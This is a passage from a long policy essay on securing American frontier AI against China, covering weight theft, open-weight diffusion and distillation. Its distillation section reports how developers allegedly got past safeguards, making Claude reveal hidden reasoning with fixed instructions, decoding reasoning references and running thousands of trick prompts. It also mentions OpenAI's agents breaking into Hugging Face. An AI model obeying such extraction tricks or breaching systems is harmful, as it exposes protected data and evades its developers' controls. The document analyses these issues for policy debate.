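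A more defensible version of the worry is that China can put pressure on researchers. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team working on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional commission on China in April 2026 that the Chinese government has both tempted and coerced AI researchers to move to China (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). An employee with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than an equally loyal one with parents in Ohio. But a company can deal with this by limiting how much any one employee can access. Lohn himself recommended that the United States attract more foreign researchers and make them feel welcome, since every one who stays is a loss to its rivals.

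Even if a company employed some spies, it could still have secrets. Most employees do not need to copy a model's weights, and a spy without access to the weights cannot take them. How much a spy can take depends on how the company organizes its work.

### The objection to classifying AI research

Andreessen and Horowitz both fear that the government will respond to espionage by classifying AI research. They trace the fear to meetings with Biden administration officials in May 2024. Andreessen later said officials had told his side, "don't do AI startups", and meant to let only a couple of cooperative companies thrive. *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they played a key part in his endorsement of Donald Trump.

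Horowitz gave his version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), where he described telling an official that AI is at its core mathematics, so restricting models amounts to outlawing mathematics. The official answered that the government could do that, because it had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s, and some of that physics was still secret. Horowitz said his jaw hit the floor. Both accounts come from investors who disliked what they heard, and an official's remark that the government could do something does not show that it planned to. The precedent is real, though, since under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons could be secret from the moment someone thought of it.

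Horowitz also wondered whether classification explains why fundamental physics has made so little progress since Einstein and von Neumann. That seems unlikely, because physicists worked out the modern theory of elementary particles in open journals in the 1960s and 1970s, and the government's secrets mostly concerned weapons and how to produce their fuel.

His broader objection is serious. If the government classified AI research, university scientists could not build on it, startups could not use it, and outsiders could not check claims about safety. Researchers might also leave for countries with fewer restrictions. People who want strong protection for frontier models can agree with all these points.

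But classifying research is very different from guarding weights. The mathematics of neural networks is in textbooks, whereas the weights of a closed model are already secret. A rule requiring a company to secure those weights properly would not restrict anyone's access to the mathematics. Andreessen's claim that AI is math is therefore an argument against classifying research, but not against requiring companies to guard their weights.

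### What the futility argument has to prove

The futility argument can be pieced together from the two men's remarks, though neither has set it all out in one place. The argument is that China badly wants American AI secrets, and companies that hire from all over the world and serve the public cannot keep a determined state out, so China will get the secrets anyway. American startups and universities will not get them, because they do not employ spies. Secrecy therefore keeps knowledge from honest Americans but not from China, and the United States would do better to share its work and move faster.

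That last comparison makes the argument attractive. Secrecy that fails to stop thieves still keeps information from everyone who obeys the law, so it can put the wrong people at a disadvantage. If protection made no difference to China, even a cheap security rule would be a bad idea.

The trouble is in the move from easy theft to inevitable theft. Let p be the chance that China obtains a model, while it is still valuable, under the security that its developer has now. Let q be the chance under better security, V the harm if China obtains it, and C the cost of the improvement. Better security is worthwhile if

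(p − q) × V > C.

Andreessen's remarks about cleaners and nightly downloads are evidence that p is high. But the futility argument works only if q is about as high as p, and he gives no evidence for that. If anything, the ease of the thefts he describes suggests that q is lower than p, because a company that a bribed cleaner can defeat could make some cheap improvements to its security. A security rule could do little if p were already close to zero.

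The inequality also leaves out time. A spy with continuing access to a company's network can take each new model as it appears, while a spy who gets in once takes one model and must start again when the company replaces it. "China has stolen our secrets" is true in both cases, but the two are very different for the company and the country. Protection is still worthwhile after a theft, because the most valuable model is usually one the company has not finished yet.

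The argument is also stronger for training methods than for model weights. Companies probably can't keep training methods from China for years, because people can easily remember them and share them. They have a much better chance of protecting weights, since they can restrict access to the files and watch for large transfers. Advocates tend to talk about "secrets" in general, which makes the difficulty of guarding ideas look like a reason not to guard weights.

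### The public record

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for China's benefit is Linwei Ding's at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. The copying began in 2022 and went on for about a year, but Google didn't discover it until the end of 2023. A grand jury indicted Ding on March 5, 2024, two days after Andreessen's post about penetration. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, involving more than two thousand pages. An FBI official quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice said Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

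The verdict is slightly narrower than that statement. A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. When prosecutors first charged Ding, an analyst told GZERO Media that it was unclear whether Beijing was directly involved. In the same article, Bill Hannas, a former CIA expert on China, said that known thefts benefiting China "number in the hundreds" and that American technology had reached China by obscure means in tens of thousands of other cases, though those figures cover all kinds of technology.

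Ding's case partly supports the pessimists, since he copied secrets from his employer, one of the world's most capable technology companies, for a year before anyone noticed. But it does not show that nothing could have stopped him, because he was moving large numbers of confidential files to an account outside the company's control, and security staff can look for that.

The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications is less clearly linked to China. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems holding the models, and that OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The episode is evidence of weak security and of how long a theft can stay hidden from the public.

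OpenAI's next known case involves an insider and, allegedly, a different government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest on October 9, 2026 of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to the complaint, he hid a recorder in an executive conference room where people often discussed confidential research and product plans. OpenAI staff found it about two days after he allegedly put it there. He is charged with intercepting oral communications.

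Prosecutors have since told a judge that Alfozan had Saudi backing and might flee, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that prosecutors also alleged a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. In late November, prosecutors said he had also photographed confidential files and uploaded others to an outside storage service, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. No court has convicted him. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported on October 24 that investigators were considering an espionage charge but had not filed one, and it mentioned no completed transfer of information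 to Saudi officials.

If the allegations are true, the case supports the futility argument in one respect, because a man backed by a foreign government got a job at a frontier developer and stayed for more than a year. It also weakens the argument, because the recorder lasted about two days. The case exposes a gap in the argument too, which considers only China. Even if Chinese intelligence had everything, OpenAI would still have good reason to keep its secrets from Saudi Arabia, criminals and its American competitors, none of whom have China's resources.

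None of these cases involves the weights of a frontier model, and no public source confirms that China has stolen any. Lohn testified that China has acquired researchers' expertise, billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies have used for distillation. He discussed the theft of weights as something China may want to do. The known leaks of weights happened in more ordinary ways. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with researchers, and in early 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model.

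This absence of evidence should not be very reassuring, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model would keep quiet about it, and the victim might not know or might not say. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, called every American frontier developer almost certainly penetrated. It may be right about access, but an intruder on a company's network is still several steps from having its best model.

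Some indirect evidence counts against the nightly downloads, at least for model weights. Lohn says that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. Chinese companies have also used thousands of accounts to distill American models, which they would not need to do if they had the weights. The Chinese state may have stolen models for its spies and soldiers without sharing them with commercial developers. That would matter a great deal for hacking, but it would not explain how Chinese industry keeps up.

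The past may also be a poor guide, because China's reasons for stealing weights are getting stronger. Lohn says those reasons were limited until recently, because Chinese developers were aiming for wide use of cheap models, and the government blocked American services and discouraged purchases of American chips. But leading models have become useful for finding software weaknesses. When he testified, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so a Chinese agency that wanted to know what the model could do would have had to steal it. The companies also held lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, which would be worth stealing even without the model.

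### How much protection is possible

How well better security can keep a state out is a matter of degree. In May 2024, two months after the exchange on X, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 general ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

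| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The last two levels differ mainly in how much the attacker will spend. RAND imagined a standard state operation as roughly a hundred people working for a year with up to $10 million, and a top-priority operation as a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion.

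At SL5, the futility argument was close to correct. RAND said that this level was not currently possible and that developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. A frontier model may well be important enough for China to make the kind of effort SL5 is meant to stop. But the lower levels were within reach, and many of RAND's recommendations were mundane. It advised developers to keep their weights on a small number of closely watched systems, reduce how many people can access them, limit how fast data can leave, run a program to detect insiders, and pay outsiders to test the defenses.

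These steps make theft slower, more expensive and easier to catch, and a spy service has to care about all three. If an operation takes a hundred people a year, those people can't spend that year on another target. If the attempt fails, the service may also lose an agent it spent years placing. So SL4 would be valuable even if China could sometimes get past it.

Developers' statements suggest that their security still needs to improve. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for its weights, aimed at criminals, ordinary insiders and other attackers without a state's full resources. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. That is roughly SL3 with an exception for the insiders who are hardest to stop. Other developers have given less detail, and none at the frontier appears to have shown publicly that it has reached SL4. In 2026 Lohn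 described these companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and he mentioned a recent leak of Anthropic's code. Andreessen's cheese comparison was crude, but it was not far wrong about companies that might face a major intelligence service.

Lohn's testimony also contains the best reason to think security can improve. He said that most major past intrusions came from lapses such as default passwords, unencrypted data and missing login checks. Fixing these takes no exceptional creativity, and AI can help by searching a network for them and explaining how to correct them.

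AI also helps attackers, as Lohn acknowledges. Defenders usually rely on several layers of protection, none of which has to be perfect, because an intruder who gets through one will probably fail at another. An AI system that never stops probing can learn where the holes in every layer are. Lohn thinks it is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. If attackers do, q will rise toward p and the futility argument will become stronger. Even then, it would justify protecting fewer things more heavily before it justified giving up.

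Researchers who must ask for access to a model work more slowly, and a company that divides its staff into compartments loses some of the conversations that produce ideas. Horowitz is right that these protections could slow America down somewhat. The slowdown would be smallest for weights, which most researchers can use through an internal service without holding a copy, and largest for ideas, which are hardest to protect anyway. A sensible policy would therefore guard the weights closely and much of the research less strictly.

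### What the atomic spies achieved

Khosla used the Manhattan Project to argue for secrecy, while Horowitz uses it to argue that secrecy is useless. Horowitz told AWG that the Soviet Union got the bomb "part for part", including the trigger mechanism, "despite all this classification". He concluded that classification "didn't do anything positive".

He is right that the Manhattan Project leaked badly. Fuchs and other spies gave Moscow detailed information on the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of it. If a desert laboratory with armed guards and censored mail could not keep its main secret, a software company in San Francisco would seem unlikely to keep its own.

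The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which means the spies saved it between about one and a half and three years. In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the saving at 18 months or more. Soviet physicists were very good, and in 1951 they tested a design of their own that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. Stolen documents also could not supply uranium, reactors or plutonium plants, and the supply of uranium held the Soviet project back for much of the time.

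Losing model weights is worse than losing training methods, because a thief who has the weights doesn't have to train the model. A techno-optimist might take some comfort from how much work remains when only the methods are stolen. Spies gave the Soviet Union the plans for the atomic bomb, and it still needed four years after Hiroshima to build one. China would likewise need chips to use stolen training methods.

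The estimates also count against Horowitz's conclusion. If espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by two years, then security good enough to stop Fuchs and the other spies would have delayed it by two years, and most American officials in 1949 would have seen some value in that. Catching Fuchs alone might have achieved part of the delay. Secrecy also worked against Germany, the enemy that the project was originally meant to beat. Germany never learned how far the Americans had got, and its captured physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima.

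Delays in AI are shorter, but so are the leads. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, so a developer does not have to protect its weights for decades, as a government would want to protect a bomb design. If Chinese models are half a year behind, a developer that prevented theft for six months after finishing each model would preserve most of the commercial lead that protection can preserve, because Chinese companies would by then have models about as good.

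## The claim that adoption matters more than secrecy

According to the diffusion argument, the country whose AI the world adopts will win the contest. Good security can preserve a lead of a few months, but a lead that short may not decide the outcome. Developers release better models every few months, and rivals soon match each one whether or not they steal it. Lasting power therefore belongs to whoever makes the models that other people build on, because those people write software around them, train specialized versions of them, and wait for the same maker's next release.

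a16z gave its fullest statement of this view in an April 2026 policy paper by Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault. They expect startups and researchers around the world to build on open models, which are cheap to obtain and easy to modify. Whoever supplies those models sets the "default layer" of AI development, in their phrase, and influences the incentives and norms that come with it. Horowitz made a similar case that month, and a16z's summary mentions how devices interpret "everything from Tiananmen Square to free speech". People outside the venture business share some of this worry. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the think tank CSIS, warned that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

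Ramaswamy and Perault don't mention theft. A reader can conclude from their paper that theft matters little only by also assuming that a stolen model wouldn't help the thief win adoption and that adoption is most of what matters.

### How widely developers use Chinese models

The paper offers three figures, and each is weaker than it looks. The best known is that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It seems to come from Martin Casado, an a16z partner who spoke to The Economist in 2025 about the startups that pitch to his firm. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) took him to mean that up to 80% of all those startups used Chinese models. According to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, Casado later explained that he meant 80% of the 20% to 30% that run open models, which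 is 16% to 24% of all the startups. If he is the source, the paper's figure extends a remark about startups seeking money from one investor to developers in general.

The paper also credits China's open models with up to 30% of the world's AI usage during certain weeks of 2025. That number comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. The study measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Chinese open models' share of the weekly total was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some later weeks, but it averaged 13.0% over the year. Open models from elsewhere averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%.

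These shares cover only OpenRouter's traffic, so they leave out people who chat with ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Google. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, so the developers who sign up for it are probably more willing than most to try an unfamiliar one.

The third figure is that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads in January 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This is closer to what a16z cares about, because people who download a model can modify it. But one company's automated systems may download the same file many times, and a download doesn't show that anybody built anything with it. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, which VC Cafe cites from the Financial Times, found a narrower lead, with Chinese developers' models accounting for 17% of downloads of new open models over a year and American developers' models for 15.8%.

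Since then the Chinese position has grown stronger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That month DeepSeek overtook Google in requests, after Google led for 51 weeks. So a16z is right that China leads in open models, even if its numbers overstate how much of the world's AI is Chinese.

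Whether this lead gives China lasting power is much less certain. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled over half of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter. By late 2025, no open model had more than a quarter of it, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had gone from nothing to substantial traffic in a single quarter. Aubakirova and colleagues saw "low switching friction" in this, which makes it harder to keep users by being the default. They also found that some early users stay with a model for a long time. A company that has trained its own version of Qwen would have more work to redo if it switched than one that only sends questions to it, so the OpenRouter data may understate how attached developers are. Still, half of the developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey used both open and closed models, so many aren't committed to either.

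### Midha's forecast

a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (January 2026) blames fear of regulation for killing American open-source development and handing AI's "infrastructure layer" to Beijing. Anjney Midha, who called open-source AI "China's game" in October 2025, had campaigned against New York's RAISE Act. *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that researchers should focus on advancing the technology, "not on navigating 50 different pieces of legislation." Midha credited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with clearing the way and predicted a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months.

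American companies released more open models, including Google's Gemma 4 in April 2026, but didn't retake the lead. In early December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

Regulation is also a doubtful explanation for the American absence. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that the proposals they blame, such as federal licensing and California's SB 1047, never became law, though they think the threat alone discouraged companies. A company that has spent billions on a model also has a commercial reason not to give it away. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, before the wave that Midha expected, and Nolan links the change to the success of DeepSeek's R1. Competition seems to have influenced OpenAI more than any change in the law did.

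### The July 2026 letter

The diffusion argument reached a much larger audience in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models that July, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the model's debut set off an industry campaign to defend open weights. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

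The campaign's main document was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24. Nvidia posted the first version, which had 25 signers, including a16z, Y Combinator, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. By August 2 the list had grown to 235 and included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

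The signers asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared training data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that open models cost less, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and let organizations control their own data. They wrote that America would win by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms.

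The letter never mentions China, and its version of the diffusion argument differs from a16z's. If the aim is for American hospitals to use AI well, a hospital that runs Kimi on its own computers is a success. For Ramaswamy and Perault, it is a loss because one more institution relies on a Chinese model. a16z signed the letter anyway, and both versions are arguments against restricting open models.

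They differ more over theft. A spy who copies an American model doesn't stop any American hospital from using AI, so the letter's aim survives the theft. But in a worldwide contest for adoption, a thief could use the stolen model to improve the open models it gives away, or even publish it under another name. a16z's version therefore gives less reason to be relaxed about theft, since stealing could be a way to win the contest for adoption. (Whether Chinese developers have improved their models by copying American ones is a separate dispute.)

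### How far behind the open models are

The argument also depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Open models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag rises to six months if an open model must score higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

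Mozilla got a similar answer in September 2026 by looking at the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. It put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla and Epoch disagree about the trend. Epoch had found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the gap had widened slightly. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so by its measure open models were catching up.

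The most recent estimate is a little lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on December 3 that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. For Ergo, the figure was 177 days.

All these estimates may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, and Epoch thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The American government's testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Outsiders also can't measure the models that American companies have finished but not released.

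The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, because some open models are American or European and some Chinese models are closed. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In 2026 the two gaps have been close in size because the best open models are Chinese, and headlines often merge them, as in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But if Moonshot stopped publishing its best work, open models would fall further behind while China would not. The national gap is therefore the better measure of what Beijing would gain from a theft.

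### The declining value of a stolen model

Suppose a rival is four months behind, both sides advance at the same steady speed, and the rival steals the leader's best weights on January 1. The rival immediately draws level. By February 1 the leader has advanced by a month, and so has the rival's own model, so the stolen model is now only three months better than what the rival would have had anyway. That advantage keeps shrinking by a month each month until May 1, when the rival's own model is as good as the stolen one and the theft has no further value.

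If the gap is g months, the gain after t months is g − t, until it reaches zero. Adding up the gain over the whole period gives

g² / 2.

For a four-month gap this comes to 8, the same as being two months further ahead for four months. That gain is real but small compared with the years that spies may have saved the Soviet bomb project, and it supports the view that one stolen model wouldn't decide a long contest.

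Repeated theft changes the result, because each new theft restores the full gain.

| How often the rival steals the best weights | Its average lag behind the leader |
|---|---|
| Never | 4 months |
| Once a year | 3.3 months |
| Every four months | 2 months |
| Every two months | 1 month |
| Every month | Half a month |

Andreessen half-seriously suggested that China was stealing OpenAI's research and code every night. A rival that stole the weights that often would have almost no lag. Anyone who thinks China has permanent access should therefore take little comfort from how quickly models age. Their rapid aging is much more reassuring if theft is rare and difficult, which is a reason to make theft harder.

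The result also depends heavily on the size of the gap, because the total gain grows with the square of the gap. China has trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, and at that distance a single theft is worth about three times as much as at four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month gap as chip controls and other pressures take effect, which would make a theft worth five times as much as at four months. So a policy that lengthens America's lead also increases the reward for theft.

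The gap may be longer than four months, which would weaken the argument. Epoch AI reports that the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on its index, and at that speed gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The four-month estimate is lower partly because it counts an open model as level with a closed one when the test results can't clearly separate them. A thief might also take a model that its developer hasn't released yet, and would then gain that model's lead over the public ones as well.

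### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the rival can run as many copies of the stolen model as it likes. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip has.

Every answer then costs money. Thompson (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, explains that free weights save a company the cost of research but not the cost of serving customers. If it takes 50 cents of computing to produce answers that sell for a dollar, then $100 million in sales costs $50 million, wherever the weights came from. Spare computing power is also hard to find. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*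 (2026). For a Chinese company that wanted to sell a stolen model to the world, the theft would be worth less than the example implies. (This may also be part of the appeal of open weights to Chinese companies, since people who download a model supply their own computers.)

Hacking and espionage need far fewer copies of a model than widespread adoption does, and for these uses a lag measured in months can understate what a country would gain from theft, because progress in hacking ability has not been steady. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said that two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. A country four months behind just after such a jump lacks abilities its rival already has, and a theft would supply them immediately.

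Open models also seem to be further behind in hacking than in general. In tests by UK AISI, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, although earlier open models had trailed by six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of a six- to seven-month lag. Kimi K3's general ability alarmed Silicon Valley, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was still well below the newest closed models at hacking.

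A hacker's gains from four months with a stolen model can also last long after the model stops providing an advantage. Suppose a Chinese agency uses a stolen model to break into a power company in February. By May its own engineers may have built something equally good, but the agency still has the files it copied and perhaps a hidden way back in. The example treats the theft as worthless from May onward, but the agency might still benefit from it years later.

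In a statement that Anthropic published three days after the letter, Dario Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. No business would adopt such a model, and the popularity of American models in Brazil or Kenya wouldn't make it less dangerous. Amodei would rather limit China's supply of chips, because he thinks China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

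The example also covers only weights, and a stolen training method stays useful for longer. If a method is worth one month of progress and the rival would otherwise have needed a year to discover it, stealing it shortens the gap from four months to three for that year. By the measure above, that is worth 12, which is 50% more than stealing the weights. The rival can also make a more lasting gain from stolen weights by training its own models on the stolen model's answers or using the stolen model to help with research. If either speeds up the rival's own work, its lag does not return to four months when the stolen model goes out of date.

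### Publishing what a thief would steal

Critics of open models object that if the danger is China getting hold of American AI, publishing the weights gives China what it would otherwise have to steal. The signers of the July letter admitted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Amodei added that it is very difficult to put safeguards on such models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them.

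The signers are right that intruders can breach closed models too, but a model that a skilled spy might steal is still harder to get than one on a public website. If breaches are the worry, better security is a more direct remedy than publication.

They also argued that defenders need strong models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article said the benefit was overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Amodei expects attackers to have an even larger advantage in biology, where defending against a new virus could take years. He would use safety tests to settle the question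 instead of assuming that openness favors either side.

The advocates' best reply is that a model's release should be judged by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. Ramaswamy and Perault call this the "marginal risk", and they cite a federal review under President Biden that recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them. For example, Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, scored 337. Chinese developers may have learned something from Ergo's design, but its release gave them no general ability they lacked.

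The same reply would fail for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. But neither the letter nor a16z's paper asks companies to publish their best models, and OpenAI and Google signed the letter while keeping theirs closed. Publishing models that are no better than China's is consistent with guarding better ones.

But a16z also wants the United States to lead in open models. That would require an American company to publish a better model than the best Chinese open one, and Chinese developers could then download it. This might help China only a little. If the American model were a month ahead of anything in China, its release would give China at most a month, and that gain would shrink in the same way as the gain from a theft. Unlike a theft, the release would also bring America users. Whether that makes the release worthwhile depends on how long those users stay, and traffic on OpenRouter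 suggests that many would leave for the next good model.

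## The claim that distillation is not theft

Distillation lets a Chinese developer learn from a closed American model without stealing its weights or waiting for someone to publish them. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale, and several officials called it theft. Many accelerationists reject that word or see no reason for the government to act, and the law gives them some support. The evidence on how much distillation has helped China is weaker than either side admits.

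### How one model learns from another

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in November 2024. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

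Each example pairs a prompt with the teacher's answer, and the student works through the answer one token at a time. It sees the prompt and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the program tries to make this sum as small as possible:

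−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the student's probability. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the sum, and if it gave 80%, only 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

When Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015, their student model learned from all the probabilities the teacher model assigned, including those for answers it didn't choose. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) explains the Chinese case the same way, with a teacher that gives one word a 90% chance and another 8%. That explanation fits a company distilling its own model. An outsider who uses a closed model normally gets only the text, so the student learns which word the teacher chose but not how likely the other word was.

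Outsiders value the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer, because a student model that sees it can imitate the method instead of having to find one from the answers alone. American developers hide or summarize this text, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Chinese developers got it anyway. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its hidden reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into the full text in a new session. Another developer tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger operation on the few that worked.

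The student gets nothing directly from the teacher's training data or design. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model. Anthropic says the teacher's safeguards don't carry over, so a student may learn how to do something dangerous without learning when to refuse. In Anthropic's experiments, gains in reasoning also spread to biology and hacking, even when the exchanges used for training contained little about either.

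Some of what is called distillation doesn't train one model to copy another's answers. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, had Claude grade other models' answers and clean up training data, and Alibaba had it help build the software in which Qwen models practice tasks. Anthropic may have good reason to forbid competitors from using Claude for this kind of engineering work.

### Breach of contract, fraud and theft

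Distillation is not illegal, as AsiaOne notes. But customers of the American companies agree to terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, which is not by itself a crime, though the company can close the account or sue. A lawsuit would do little against a company in Hangzhou that got its access from a reseller who signed up under a false name.

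Copyright doesn't much support the charge of theft either. Under American law, it requires a human author, so nobody owns the copyright in text that a model wrote on its own. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers made this point when the White House accused Moonshot of theft.

Trade-secret law gives the American companies a better argument. The federal statute lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret, but it expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works. A distiller who lies about who he is arguably does both. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's website. A federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to misappropriating the database behind them,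 even though anyone could look up a single quote. Anthropic could make a similar argument about 151 million answers, but it would first have to show that the abilities of a model it sells to the public are a secret.

Anthropic says that the services supplying Chinese developers opened thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. These are crimes whatever the buyer does with the model's answers, even if distillation itself is not theft.

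The campaigns also had victims who weren't competitors. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and kept at least some of the answers for training. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person to what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi, and the footage went to an American company. The claim that distillation is not theft is fair when applied to the technique, but it doesn't accurately describe what these companies allegedly did to get their data.

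### The accusations of 2026

The public dispute began in February, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had suffered distillation attacks. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with three Chinese companies, and Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar complaint in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricking models into exposing proprietary information.

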